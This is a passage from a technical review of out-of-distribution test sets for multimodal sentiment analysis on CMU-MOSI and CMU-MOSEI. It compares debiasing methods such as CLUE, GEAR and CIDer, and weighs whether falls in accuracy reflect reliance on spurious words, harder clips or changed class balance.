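| MISA | 82.17 | 74.48 | 7.7 | 83.52 | 75.90 | 7.6 |
| Self-MM | 83.71 | 74.68 | 9.0 | 84.14 | 76.70 | 7.4 |

Every model is less accurate on the shifted sets. The drops on CMU-MOSEI are far too large to be sampling error. The evidence is weaker on CMU-MOSI, because with 400 OOD clips and about 280 IID clips, chance could easily produce a difference of 3 points, or more if the clips come from only a few speakers. The fact that all six models drop adds little evidence, since they were all tested on the same clips.

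The seven-class falls on CMU-MOSEI range from 7.5 points for Self-MM to 17.2 for LMF. On CMU-MOSI they range from 5.4 to 8.5.

The next table gives the accuracies on the balanced sets of 2023, again under the negative/non-negative scheme.

| Dataset | Model | IID | Text | Sound | Images | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSEI | MISA | 82.91 | 79.06 | 80.09 | 80.64 | 77.32 |
| MOSEI | MAG-BERT | 83.14 | 79.15 | 80.40 | 80.65 | 77.83 |
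| MOSEI | Self-MM | 84.69 | 80.53 | 81.53 | 81.40 | 78.75 |
| MOSEI | CENet | 82.77 | 78.61 | 80.32 | 80.89 | 77.29 |
| MOSEI | CubeMLP | 83.38 | 79.33 | 80.65 | 81.05 | 77.98 |
| MOSI | MISA | 82.66 | 78.42 | 81.24 | 81.33 | 76.97 |
| MOSI | MAG-BERT | 83.04 | 79.20 | 82.29 | 81.59 | 77.55 |
| MOSI | Self-MM | 82.95 | 79.20 | 81.36 | 81.66 | 78.23 |
| MOSI | CENet | 82.27 | 79.79 | 80.68 | 81.19 | 78.04 |
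| MOSI | CubeMLP | 81.73 | 79.40 | 79.94 | 80.52 | 78.23 |

On CMU-MOSEI, accuracy falls by an average of 4.0 points on the text set, 2.8 on the sound set, 2.5 on the image set and 5.5 on the combined set. The larger fall for text than for sound or images fits the usual view that these models rely more on words than on voices or faces. It may also arise because the search balances thousands of words directly but only 100 rough clusters of sounds or images.

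On CMU-MOSI, accuracy falls by an average of 3.3 points for text, 1.4 for sound, 1.3 for images and 4.7 for the combined set. The sound and image results are very weak evidence, because keeping a random 498 of the 686 clips would typically change a model's score by about 0.9 points. Keeping a random 343 would typically change it by about 1.4 points, so the fall on the combined set is harder to attribute to chance.

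Here too, the drop in accuracy depends on the label scheme. Without neutral clips, accuracy falls by an average of 3.8 points instead of 2.5 on the CMU-MOSEI image set, and by 4.5 instead of 4.0 on the text set.

*Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* reports two-class accuracy without stating which scheme it uses. Its scores on the original CMU-MOSI test set suggest negative/positive. When all the input is deleted, several models give every clip the same label and score 42.2 per cent. No whole number of clips out of 686 rounds to that percentage, so the paper must have excluded some clips, presumably the neutral ones. In the results that follow, IID scores are for the original datasets and OOD scores are for the 2025 division.

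| Model | MOSEI IID | MOSEI OOD | Fall | MOSI IID | MOSI OOD | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD | 85.2 | 73.0 | 12.2 | 84.2 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
| GLoMo | 86.2 | 73.8 | 12.4 | 84.8 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| DLF | 83.7 | 74.0 | 9.7 | 83.8 | 72.2 | 11.6 |
| EMT-DLFR | 82.9 | 71.2 | 11.7 | 83.4 | 74.8 | 8.6 |
| LNLN | 85.4 | 76.8 | 8.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 8.1 |
| DiCMoR | 85.2 | 73.8 | 11.4 | 85.4 | 74.5 | 10.9 |

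The ranking of the models also changes. DiCMoR has the best IID score on CMU-MOSI but comes fourth on the OOD set, and LNLN replaces GLoMo as the best model on CMU-MOSEI. With seven classes, the same models lose much less, 2.9 to 5.0 points on CMU-MOSEI and 0.7 to 5.4 on CMU-MOSI.

### Why the falls differ

MAG-BERT, MISA and Self-MM were evaluated on both the 2022 and the 2023 test sets. On CMU-MOSEI, their accuracy fell by 7.7 to 9.0 points on the shifted set and by only 3.9 to 4.2 points on the balanced text set, although their IID scores were similar.

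Part of the reason is that a shortcut can be less accurate than guessing on a shifted test. The classifier described earlier, which answers "negative" whenever a clip contains "movie", falls from 70 per cent to 30 on clips with that word when the proportions of positive and negative clips are reversed. On balanced clips it would score 50 per cent, a fall half as large. The 2022 search did not reverse every word, so the real difference between the two tests should be smaller than in this example.

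Each balanced set is a subset of the IID test set it is compared with. In CMU-MOSI, Self-MM scores 82.95 per cent on all 686 clips and 79.20 on the balanced text set. If that set is half of the original, Self-MM must score about 86.7 per cent on the half that Sun and colleagues discarded. The two halves would then differ by 7.5 points. The reported fall is half that because the IID average includes the harder clips. The 2022 IID and OOD sets have no clips in common, so overlap does not reduce the difference between their scores.

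The training data also differ. Taking a shifted test set out of a fixed pool strengthens the correlation in the remaining clips, and the effect grows with the size of the test set. In the earlier example, moving 120 of 1,000 "movie" clips raised the negative share in training from 60 to about 65 per cent. Moving 300 clips with the same mix of labels would raise it to 75. The 2025 test set takes up 31 per cent of CMU-MOSI, compared with 18 per cent for the 2022 OOD set, so it could distort the training data more. The 2023 sets do not change the training data at all.

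The 2025 falls also include any effect of the change in training data, because the IID scores come from models trained on the original training set and the OOD scores from models trained on the new one. In 2022 and 2023, Sun and colleagues tested the same trained models on both IID and OOD clips.

Finally, the balance of the classes changes, most visibly in the 2025 version of CMU-MOSEI. When the paper's missing-input tests remove all of the input, a model will usually predict the class that was more common in training. On the original test set, most models that did this scored 62.9 per cent. On the OOD set, four scored 40.7 per cent and three others came within 0.3 points of that. The class more common in training therefore makes up only about two fifths of the OOD test set.

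A change in class balance alone could lower a model's accuracy. A hypothetical model that is right on 90 per cent of positive clips and 77 per cent of negative ones would score 85.2 per cent if 62.9 per cent of the clips were positive, but 82.3 per cent if 40.7 per cent were. It would lose almost 3 points without any change in how it handles words. It would score 83.5 per cent on a set with equal classes, so the change in class balance may also account for some of the falls on the 2023 sets of CMU-MOSEI.

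The seven-class results fit this explanation. The class that the models guess without any input makes up 41.4 per cent of the original CMU-MOSEI test set and 38.7 per cent of the OOD one, a much smaller change, and accuracy falls by only 3 to 5 points. But class balance can't explain all of the drops. In the two-class version of CMU-MOSI, the models lose 8 to 12 points, although a model that always guesses the same class scores about the same on the original set (42.2 per cent) as on the OOD set (43.4).

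Because of these differences, an OOD score means little unless the reader knows which version of the test set was used. GEAR, the debiasing method Sun and colleagues introduced with the balanced sets, scored 82.3 per cent on their CMU-MOSEI text set under the negative/positive scheme, but 69.8 per cent on the 2025 set. A different team trained it the second time, which may explain part of the gap, but a reader who saw both scores labelled "OOD MOSEI" could easily conclude that the method had failed to replicate.

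### Which version later papers use

*Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* tests all its models, including GEAR and the 2022 debiasing method, on its own data split. Its OOD results can therefore be compared with one another but not with those in the two earlier papers.

Two other papers from 2025 report OOD results. Jiang and colleagues evaluate a method for separating causal features from shortcuts on CMU-MOSI, CMU-MOSEI and the Chinese dataset CH-SIMS, as well as in "out-of-distribution (OOD) settings". *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests a related method on sentiment, humour and sarcasm, "along with OOD test sets". Neither abstract specifies how the OOD sets were constructed, and both papers cite the 2022 and 2023 work, so the citations don't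 show which construction was used.

The number of test clips is a better guide. For CMU-MOSI, a test set of 400 clips indicates the 2022 version. A test set of 686 clips could be either the original or the 2025 version, so a reader also needs to know which clips the model was trained on.

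## Do methods that subtract or down-weight word cues generalise better?

The first two sets of OOD tests each came with a debiasing method. CLUE (Sun et al., 2022) subtracts the part of a prediction that comes from the text alone. GEAR (Sun et al., 2023) gives less weight in training to clips that a model can predict from superficial features. In their original papers, both methods beat ordinary models on most OOD tests, usually by 1 to 4 points. But when another team ran them on the 2025 test sets, several models without debiasing did better than either.

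### CLUE subtracts the effect of the text

CLUE extends an existing multimodal model, such as MAG-BERT, with a second, simpler model that takes only the words as input. Sun and colleagues distinguish between the direct and indirect effects of words on a prediction. In the direct effect, the words act on their own, so "movie" can count as a negative sign whatever the speaker's tone. In the indirect effect, the model first combines the words with the sound and images, so an excited voice can increase the weight it gives to "great". CLUE is designed to remove the direct effect and keep the indirect one.

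The definitions come from causal inference. Let Y(t, m) be the output for a clip with text t and combined representation m, and let t₀ and m₀ stand for missing text and a missing combined representation. Then:

Total effect = Y(t, m) − Y(t₀, m₀)

Direct effect of text = Y(t, m₀) − Y(t₀, m₀)

Indirect effect = total effect − direct effect = Y(t, m) − Y(t, m₀)

The term Y(t, m₀) is counterfactual. It is the output the system would give if it had the text but no combined representation.

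For each class, the text branch produces a number T and the multimodal model a number M. CLUE adds them and takes the logarithm of the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For the counterfactual term it replaces M with D, a number that it learns in training and uses for every clip. The final score of a class is

log σ(T + M) − τ log σ(T + D)

and CLUE predicts the class with the highest score. The setting τ controls how much of the text's effect it removes. At τ = 0 nothing is removed, and at τ = 1 the score is exactly the indirect effect. (This τ has nothing to do with the temperature in simulated annealing.)

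Suppose somebody praises a film, but the text branch scores the negative class higher because it has learned to associate "movie" with negative sentiment. For simplicity, D is zero for both classes.

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Text branch, T | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Multimodal model, M | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary prediction, log σ(T + M) | −0.26 | −0.37 |
| Text alone, log σ(T + D) | −0.31 | −0.69 |
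| CLUE's score with τ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The ordinary prediction is negative, and the subtraction corrects it to positive.

But the subtraction treats "terrible" in the same way as "movie". For a hostile clip, the text branch might give scores of 2.0 for negative and −1.0 for positive, and the multimodal model 1.5 and −0.5. With τ = 1, CLUE still correctly predicts "negative", with a score of 0.10 against −0.39 for "positive". With τ = 1.5, it predicts "positive", with 0.27 against 0.16, although both models scored "negative" higher. In the extreme case where the multimodal model adds nothing (M = D), any τ above 1 makes CLUE choose whichever class the text branch scores lower.

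In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a negative clip contains "example", "they're" and "believe", which lean positive in the training data. Both branches favour the positive class, yet CLUE's subtraction makes the final answer negative. That answer is correct, but the same subtraction could overturn a correct answer in a clip where the words do express the speaker's opinion.

During training, CLUE fits both the combined prediction and the text-only prediction to the labels. Another loss term adjusts D so that the two predictions have a similar scale. The text branch uses GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. Sun and colleagues expect BERT to work better here. It might not, because a text branch that understands phrases like "not bad" would also make CLUE subtract more of the genuine meaning.

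The next table gives accuracy without and with CLUE on the 2022 test sets, under the negative/non-negative scheme.

| Model | MOSEI IID | MOSEI OOD | MOSI IID | MOSI OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAG-BERT | 82.82 → 84.62 | 74.59 → 78.34 | 83.91 → 84.37 | 75.57 → 77.25 |
| MISA | 82.17 → 84.51 | 74.48 → 77.17 | 83.52 → 84.07 | 75.90 → 78.25 |
| Self-MM | 83.71 → 84.52 | 74.68 → 77.76 | 84.14 → 84.31 | 76.70 → 78.75 |

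The gains of 2.7 to 3.8 points on the shifted set of CMU-MOSEI amount to 46 to 64 clips out of 1,715. On CMU-MOSI, the gains amount to seven to nine clips out of 400, which is much weaker evidence.

Accuracy also rises on the IID sets, where Sun and colleagues did not use the subtraction. Part of the reason may be that the plain models predict a score from −3 to +3, while the versions with CLUE choose directly between the classes. Some of the OOD gain may therefore not come from debiasing. On CMU-MOSEI, MISA gains 2.69 points on the OOD set and 2.34 on the IID set, so its drop in accuracy from IID to OOD shrinks only from 7.69 points to 7.34. For MAG-BERT and Self-MM, the drop shrinks by about 2 points.

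The ablations, in which Sun and colleagues removed one component at a time, are more favourable to CLUE. Without the training loss for the text-only prediction, IID accuracy on CMU-MOSEI stayed between 84.3 and 85.1 per cent, but OOD accuracy dropped to between 73.5 and 74.5 per cent, roughly the level of the plain models. So whatever raised the IID scores did not help on the shifted set, and the text branch seems necessary for the OOD gain.

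Without the loss for the combined prediction, accuracy was 80.31 per cent on the IID set and 65.49 per cent on the OOD set. These scores are the same whichever multimodal model CLUE started from, presumably because only the text branch still contributed to the predictions. Accuracy fell by almost 15 points between the two sets, more than twice the 6 to 7 points for the complete versions with CLUE. This supports the idea that a model using words alone loses the most accuracy under the shift. Removing the term that adjusts D lowered OOD accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.42 points, although Sun and colleagues call a proper D "crucial for optimal performance".

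### CLUE is told which test it faces

Sun and colleagues report CLUE's ordinary prediction on the IID test and its subtracted prediction on the OOD test, so the 84.62 and 78.34 per cent for MAG-BERT are the scores of two different classifiers. Somebody using CLUE on new clips would have to choose one without knowing whether the words still relate to sentiment as they did in training. That choice depends on how the subtracted prediction does on the IID test and how the ordinary one does on the OOD test, and the paper gives neither figure. Subtraction may lower the score on ordinary clips only slightly, or by more than it raises the score on shifted ones.

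It is also unclear how Sun and colleagues chose τ. They searched from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.15 and write that they found the best settings using the multimodal model's output on the IID validation set. This works for settings that affect training, but CLUE uses τ only when subtracting the text-only prediction, so the multimodal model's output is the same for every τ. If they instead compared predictions after subtraction on that set, a low τ would probably have scored best, because word cues still predict sentiment there.

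Their splits contain no OOD validation set, so the only shifted clips available for choosing τ were the test clips. Nothing in the paper shows that they chose τ this way. Picking the luckiest of 17 values could not by itself explain a gain of 64 clips, but tuning τ on the test clips would have matched the strength of the correction to the particular shift in the test.

Similar problems had already come up in visual question answering (VQA), where a program answers questions about pictures. Sun and colleagues adapted CLUE from a method for that task. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues criticised three practices in the use of VQA-CP, the standard OOD benchmark for VQA. Most published methods relied on knowledge of how the test set differed from the training set, and often simply inverted the training distribution, for example by answering mostly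 "yes" where the common training answer was "no". Researchers used the OOD test set to choose between models. They also measured in-distribution accuracy only after retraining the models on other, more balanced data. Teney and colleagues found that even a method that generated answers at random could beat the best published results on some types of question.

CLUE changes the prediction rule between tests instead of retraining the model but, as with retraining, no single classifier achieves both reported scores. It is unknown whether its developers selected τ on the test set. The complaint about inversion applies if τ is above 1, because CLUE then treats a word's positive association partly as evidence against the positive class. Inversion would help less on the 2022 sets than on VQA-CP, though, because the annealing search did not reverse every word's association.

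A balanced test set offers a partial check, because ignoring a misleading word still helps there but inverting its association does not. On the balanced text set of CMU-MOSEI, Sun and colleagues report 80.91 per cent for CLUE and 80.53 for plain Self-MM, a lead of 0.4 points, compared with 3.1 for Self-MM with CLUE on the shifted set. On CMU-MOSI, CLUE's 2-point lead on the shifted set becomes a 0.2-point deficit on the balanced one (78.97 against 79.20), which is less than one clip and effectively a tie. One would expect this if inversion produced some of the gain on the shifted sets. But the balanced sets also leave less accuracy to recover, and the 2023 paper does not specify which multimodal model it combined with CLUE.

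### GEAR gives less weight to easy clips

GEAR makes its predictions the same way on every test, so it avoids this problem. For each of text, sound and images, it has a "robust" part and a "biased" part, and only the robust parts contribute to the final prediction. The biased parts help decide how much each clip counts in training. GEAR is based on the assumption, from earlier work on images, that a model learns superficial features before the ones that matter.

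GEAR trains its biased parts with a loss that exaggerates this tendency. With an ordinary absolute-error loss, every clip pushes the model towards its label with the same force. GEAR multiplies that force by 2/(1 + eᵈ), where d is the current error on the sentiment scale. The factor is 1 when the error is zero, 0.54 when it is one and 0.09 when it is three. A biased part therefore learns mostly from clips it already predicts well.

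If a biased part predicts a clip accurately, GEAR takes this as a sign that the clip fits a superficial pattern. Let b be the biased error, either the smallest or the average of the errors for text, sound and images, and let r be the error of the robust prediction. Apart from a constant that the paper leaves open, the weight of the clip is

w = 1/(1 + r/b) = b/(b + r)

Suppose the biased text part has learned to associate "movie" with negative sentiment. For a negative clip rated −2, it predicts −1.8 and the robust prediction is −1, so b = 0.2, r = 1 and w is about 0.17. For a positive clip rated +2, it predicts −1 and the robust prediction is +1, so b = 3, r = 1 and w = 0.75. The clip that contradicts the cue gets 4.5 times as much weight, which should make the robust part less likely to learn the cue.

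GEAR also swaps biased features between clips. If smiles tend to occur with yellow backgrounds and frowns with purple ones, the swaps create artificial examples of smiles with purple backgrounds. The robust part must still predict the label of the clip the smile came from.

GEAR's weak point is its assumption that easy clips are biased. "This is terrible" is easy to classify because "terrible" clearly expresses the speaker's opinion. The biased part of the model is likely to learn "terrible" as well as spurious cues such as "movie", and GEAR then also gives less weight to the clips in which the speaker's opinion is clearest.

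GEAR averages 82.52 per cent on CMU-MOSEI and 83.22 on CMU-MOSI over the four OOD sets under the negative/positive scheme. The best competing averages are 81.07 (MISA) and 82.28 (Self-MM), so the gains are 1.45 and 0.94 points. Sun and colleagues report the CMU-MOSI gain as 1.14, but that is the figure for the negative/non-negative scheme. GEAR keeps its accuracy on the IID sets, where it is slightly ahead of all the other models under the negative/positive scheme.

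GEAR's advantage is less clear on the text sets. Under the negative/non-negative scheme, GEAR scores 80.99 per cent on CMU-MOSEI and CLUE scores 80.91. On CMU-MOSI, GEAR is 0.7 points ahead of CENet, an ordinary model, a difference of two or three clips. Sun and colleagues mark GEAR's improvement over all the baselines as statistically significant but don't state which test sets they mean. The claim cannot apply to every set, because MAG-BERT scores higher than GEAR on the CMU-MOSI sound set (82.29 against 82.22).

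The ablations use the sets that balance text, sound and images together, again under the negative/positive scheme.

| Version of GEAR | MOSEI | MOSI |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.22 | 82.09 |
| All clips weighted equally | 78.84 | 81.37 |
| Ordinary loss for the biased parts | 79.88 | 80.12 |
| No swapping | 80.32 | 81.47 |

On CMU-MOSEI, GEAR without its weights scores lower than plain MISA, which scores 79.60 per cent. GEAR's gain therefore seems to come from the weights rather than the network's design.

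On CMU-MOSI, GEAR does worse with weights from a biased part trained with an ordinary loss than with no weights. Such a biased part probably learns more of the genuine sentiment, so GEAR would down-weight clips it shouldn't. That would confirm that treating easy clips as biased is risky, but the two versions differ by only about four clips.

Sun and colleagues also calculated the weights without the biased text error. This lowered accuracy on the text sets by 1.1 points for CMU-MOSEI and 1.0 for CMU-MOSI, which is modest evidence that GEAR responds to word cues.

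### The rankings change when another team runs the methods

*Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* compares CLUE and GEAR with seven other models and its own method, CIDer. The next table shows two-class accuracy on the 2025 OOD sets for some of these methods.

| Method | Designed for | MOSI OOD | MOSEI OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDer | missing data and distribution shifts | 78.1 | 78.7 |
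| LNLN | missing data | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| GLoMo | combining text, sound and images | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| DMD | combining text, sound and images | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| CLUE | removing text bias | 73.7 | 73.0 |
| GEAR | removing bias in all three | 71.6 | 69.8 |

GEAR was ahead of CLUE in the 2023 paper and is behind it here. LNLN beats CLUE by 3.4 points and GEAR by 5.5 on CMU-MOSI, although it has no component for removing spurious correlations. It is designed to protect language, as the most informative source, when parts of a clip are missing. This is almost the opposite of subtracting the text's effect, so the result is some evidence against the theory that relying on text is the main problem. On CMU-MOSEI, GEAR loses 14.9 points between the original test set and the OOD set, more than any other model in the comparison.

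These results don't necessarily refute the methods. Retraining a method on a new split means choosing its settings again, and its inventors may do this better than a team using it as a baseline. GEAR seems to need such tuning, since Sun and colleagues weighted the biased parts' loss by 10 on CMU-MOSEI and 18 on CMU-MOSI. For CLUE, a value of τ that suited the 2022 shift may be wrong for the 2025 one.

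The input features also differ. The 2025 team combined CLUE with MAG-BERT, which needs word-aligned data, and produced that data with an automatic alignment step whose training they call unstable. CLUE may therefore have received worse input than in its original tests. The changed class balance in the 2025 version of CMU-MOSEI could also affect some methods more than others.

Even so, a debiasing method has to work on data that differs from what its developers tuned it on. The comparison shows that CLUE and GEAR do not reliably keep their advantages when other researchers test them on a new split. CIDer's lead deserves similar caution, since each of the three methods has the best average OOD accuracy in the paper that introduced it.

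CIDer also subtracts a text-only prediction, but bases it on fewer words. In a copy of each clip's text, it masks every word except those that are both among the 100 most frequent in the dataset and unevenly distributed between the classes. It then subtracts τ times the prediction for this reduced text. The reduced text would probably keep "movie" but not a rarer word such as "diabolical", so CIDer should subtract less of the genuine sentiment than CLUE does.

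A word counts as uneven if the standard deviation of its counts across the classes is at least a tenth of their mean. With two classes, this means that at least 55 per cent of its occurrences are in one class. The rule does not adjust for class size. If 60 per cent of the training clips are positive, a word unrelated to sentiment will also be about 60 per cent positive, and CIDer will treat it as a suspicious cue. The 100 most frequent words may also include "not" and "good".

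Unlike CLUE, CIDer uses the subtraction on both the IID and OOD tests, so its two scores come from the same prediction rule. It scores 85.5 per cent on the original CMU-MOSEI test set and 78.7 on the OOD set. Its debiasing module also raised the OOD accuracy of two other models. On CMU-MOSI, DLF rose from 72.2 to 74.6 per cent and MPLMM from 70.9 to 74.6. On CMU-MOSEI, they gained 2.2 and 5.5 points respectively.

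These gains may come from the module's second component rather than from better handling of words. This component adjusts for how common each class is and treats all classes as equally common at test time. The class balance changes in the 2025 version of CMU-MOSEI, so a model that is no longer biased towards the class more common in training will gain accuracy there regardless of how it handles words.

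An ablation of CIDer on the OOD set of CMU-MOSI is also hard to reconcile with the claim that its subtraction and class adjustment each remove a separate bias. Averaged over tests with increasing amounts of missing input, the complete version scored 65.8 per cent, compared with 62.1 without the subtraction, 61.7 without the class adjustment and 64.1 without either. Using either component alone therefore gave a lower score than using neither.

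### Separating causes from shortcuts inside the model

Two methods from 2025 change the model's internal representation instead of the prediction rule or the clip weights. Both split that representation into a shortcut part and a causal part, and use the causal part for the final prediction.

MMCI, by Jiang and colleagues, links words, sounds and images in a network and splits the influence along every link into a causal share and a shortcut share that add up to 1. It trains the shortcut part to give every class the same probability. It then combines the causal features of one clip with the shortcut features of others, and trains the model to predict the first clip's label whichever shortcut features it is paired with. CaMIB, also by Jiang and colleagues, uses the same two training steps, but first compresses the text, sound and images to filter out noise, and then uses a learned mask to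 divide the combined features into causal and shortcut parts.

MMCI's requirement that the shortcut part make uniform predictions is strange, because a shortcut does predict the label in the training data. If the shortcut part encoded that a clip mentions "movie", it could predict the label better than chance, and training would penalise it. The causal part lowers its loss by using that information. This step therefore separates informative features from uninformative ones, and "movie" can easily end up in the causal part. GEAR does the opposite and trains its biased parts to predict the label as well as easy cues allow. The MMCI paper acknowledges that its constraint cannot guarantee a perfect separation.

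CaMIB tries to guide its causal part with an "instrumental variable", which in statistics is a variable that affects the outcome only through the cause under study and is unrelated to the confounders. CaMIB computes this variable from the clip's own text, sound and images. It could therefore still include confounders such as the word "movie" or a blue background, so the method does not guarantee a true instrumental variable.

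On an OOD version of CMU-MOSI, MMCI scores 81.2 per cent under the negative/non-negative scheme and 83.3 under the negative/positive one. The fairest comparison is with ITHP, an ordinary model that also uses DeBERTa and was run by MMCI's developers themselves. ITHP scores 79.5 and 81.3, which puts MMCI 1.7 and 2.0 points ahead. But MMCI was already 1.3 and 1.1 points ahead on the standard test set, so its additional advantage under the shift is 0.4 to 0.9 points, which would be two to four clips in a test set of 400.

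The other comparisons in the same table are less informative. Even without debiasing, ITHP scores higher than CLUE, whose 78.8 per cent comes from the 2022 paper. The choice of language model may explain this. On the standard CMU-MOSI test, replacing BERT with DeBERTa in MAG-BERT's design raised accuracy from 84.2 to 86.1 per cent.

The table also mixes test sets. The scores for CLUE and Self-MM come from the 2022 shifted set, but GEAR's scores match its results on its own balanced text set. GEAR therefore appears to be 3.8 points better than Self-MM, but the difference is 1.3 points when both are tested on the balanced set.

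The CaMIB paper claims "particularly notable improvements under distribution shifts", but the method's design gives no strong reason to expect that these come from ignoring spurious words. MMCI's ablations do not show whether that method's improvements come from ignoring such words either, because they use the standard CMU-MOSI test. Removing the step that mixes features from different clips lowers accuracy there from 89.3 to 86.9 per cent under the negative/positive scheme. The step therefore helps on IID data, but a model can also improve on such data by making better use of shortcuts.

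## Does a fall in accuracy prove that a model relied on spurious words?

Every model in the 2022 comparison scored lower on the shifted test sets than on the IID ones. Sun and colleagues wrote that this "confirms" that spurious correlations between words and labels hurt generalisation. A year later, Sun and colleagues wrote that the fall in accuracy on their balanced sets "demonstrates" the same thing. Researchers still interpret the test sets this way. *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (2026) calls the 2022 version of CMU-MOSI "a challenging benchmark for evaluating model robustness" because the search changed the correlations between words and sentiment.

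A fall in accuracy does not prove that a model relied on spurious words. Changing the link between words and labels would lower the accuracy of a model that used it, but the search for test sentences may also have changed other things that matter, such as how hard the sentences are to classify or the sizes of the classes. Those changes could lower accuracy even if the model didn't use the link. Some of the test sets are also small enough for chance to produce much of the fall.

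### Harder sentences

The search adds up differences over all words, so it shifts the share of negative clips for "great" as well as for "movie". Positive clips with "movie" are easy to find and can be plain, as in "I loved this movie". In negative clips with "great", however, the speaker has usually negated the word, used it ironically or set it against a larger complaint, as in "the cast was great but I wanted my money back". If a tenth of the clips with "great" are negative and the search raises that share to half, such constructions become five times as common among clips with "great".

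A model may misread these clips because it has learned that "great" is a positive sign. Gardner and colleagues would count that as a fault too, since they treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. But such errors are not evidence that the model relies on "movie", and people would probably also make more mistakes on these clips. Zhu, Hu and colleagues report in *Multimodal Invariant Sentiment Representation Learning* that conflicts between the sentiment of words, sound and images are common in the existing video datasets and limit performance. Irony often causes such conflicts, so a search for negative clips with "great" will tend to find them.

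A larger share of hard examples can lower accuracy a good deal. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) compares the accuracy of image classifiers on a standard test set and on a newly collected one. It illustrates the difference between the two with a simple model, in which a test set consists of easy and hard examples and every classifier's error rate is κ times as high on the hard ones. If a is the accuracy on easy examples and p is the share of hard ones, then

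accuracy = (1 − p)a + p(1 − κ(1 − a))

If a classifier is right on 90 per cent of the easier examples (a = 0.9) and makes errors four times as often on the hard ones (κ = 4), it is right on 60 per cent of the hard ones. When the share of hard examples, p, rises from 20 to 50 per cent, its overall accuracy falls from 84 to 75 per cent. This fall of 9 percentage points is about the average on the shifted set of CMU-MOSEI.

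The formula also predicts that all classifiers' error rates will grow by the same factor, because a cancels out when one error rate is divided by the other. In the example, the factor is 1.56. The six ordinary models of 2022 come close to this pattern, as their error rates on CMU-MOSEI grow by factors of 1.43 to 1.56. Their ranking also stays the same, except that TFN and MulT change places. This is what one would expect if the OOD clips were simply harder for all models. It doesn't rule out shortcuts, though, because six models trained on the same transcripts may rely on the same words to a similar degree. CLUE's text-only branch has a larger factor, 1.75, which fits the shortcut explanation. But it also fits the explanation that the clips are harder, because a model without access to the speaker's tone will miss more of the irony.

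Looking inside a model would not easily show whether it relied on spurious words, either. According to *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), networks process examples from rare subgroups much as they process truly ambiguous ones. A negative clip with "great" could be from a rare subgroup, ambiguous, or both.

Mixed sentences, which contain both positive and negative expressions, may also cause difficulty because their overall label is hard to decide. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* uses the term "mixed sentences" differently, for transcripts with stray words from a neighbouring clip. The stray words in its three examples, such as "this is financial" and "very aware of", would not mislead a person about the speaker's opinion. All three clips are about retirement savings or losses on shares and may well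 come from a single video, so they provide little evidence of how common the error is. One of them is also mixed in the ordinary sense, since the speaker calls something "absolutely correct" and then adds a warning.

The OOD part may contain more faulty clips than the IID part, which could explain some of the fall in accuracy. A clip that includes a stray "great" from the neighbouring clip, or that annotators mislabelled, is likely to pair a word with an unusual label, and the search is designed to find such pairings. Faulty clips may be common. *Multimodal End-to-End Sparse Model for Emotion Recognition* (2021) reports many misaligned samples in CMU-MOSEI, and the paper's cleaned version has 20,477 clips, about 12 per cent fewer than the 23,259 it gives for the dataset. Nobody appears to have counted the faulty clips in each part of the 2022 division.

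### Different class shares

The proportion of examples in each class also changed in at least one of the later test sets, which is called label shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a program that learns to detect pneumonia while the disease is rare. The program becomes less accurate when the disease spreads, because its predictions still reflect the higher proportion of healthy patients in its training data.

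CMU-MOSEI has unequal classes too. *Multi-task Learning for Multi-modal Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2019) counts 3,281 non-negative and 1,344 negative clips in the test set, so 71 per cent are non-negative. The share in the training set is the same. Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of the non-negative clips and 65 per cent of the negative ones. Its accuracy is then

0.71 × 90 + 0.29 × 65 ≈ 83 per cent

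If the classes were equal in size, the model's accuracy would be 77.5 per cent. It would lose more than 5 points without any change in how it uses words, a larger fall than the average of 4 points on the balanced text set of CMU-MOSEI.

Sun and colleagues do not report the class shares of that set, but the positive and negative shares can't be far from equal. If every word occurs in as many positive clips as negative ones, the two classes have the same total number of words, counting each word once per clip. They must then have the same number of clips, unless the clips in one class are longer. Balancing words therefore nearly always balances the classes too, apart from any neutral clips.

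How much this lowers accuracy depends on how unevenly the models treat the two classes, and the 2023 paper does not give accuracy by class. Its sound and image sets allow a rough estimate of the effect. Both were built to have equal numbers of positive and negative clips, and any change in their words is incidental. The models in this field also make little use of sound and images. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts*, six models scored 84.2 to 85.5 per cent on CMU-MOSI from text alone and 83.4 to 85.4 per cent from text, sound and images together. Removing shortcuts in sound should therefore hardly affect accuracy, yet accuracy on CMU-MOSEI fell by 2.8 points on the sound set.

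Class shares could explain all of that. An average model would lose 2.8 points if it were right on 87 per cent of non-negative clips and 74 per cent of negative ones, which is quite believable. If the text set has the same class shares as the sound set, then the words, genuine and spurious together, could account for only a little over 1 of the 4 points lost on it. On CMU-MOSI, where the two classes were originally closer in size, accuracy falls by only 1.4 points on the sound set and by 3.3 on the text set. The words could account for the difference of about 2 points, though chance alone would typically account for 1.4 in a set of that size.

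This estimate is rough, because the two papers use different models and the sound clusters may contain genuine cues. But it suggests that one can't take the 4-point fall on CMU-MOSEI as a measure of word shortcuts.

The shifted sets of 2022 have no comparable check because their class shares are unreported. In the 2025 version of CMU-MOSEI, the class shares changed so much that the model in the worked example would lose 5.5 points, about half the ordinary models' loss.

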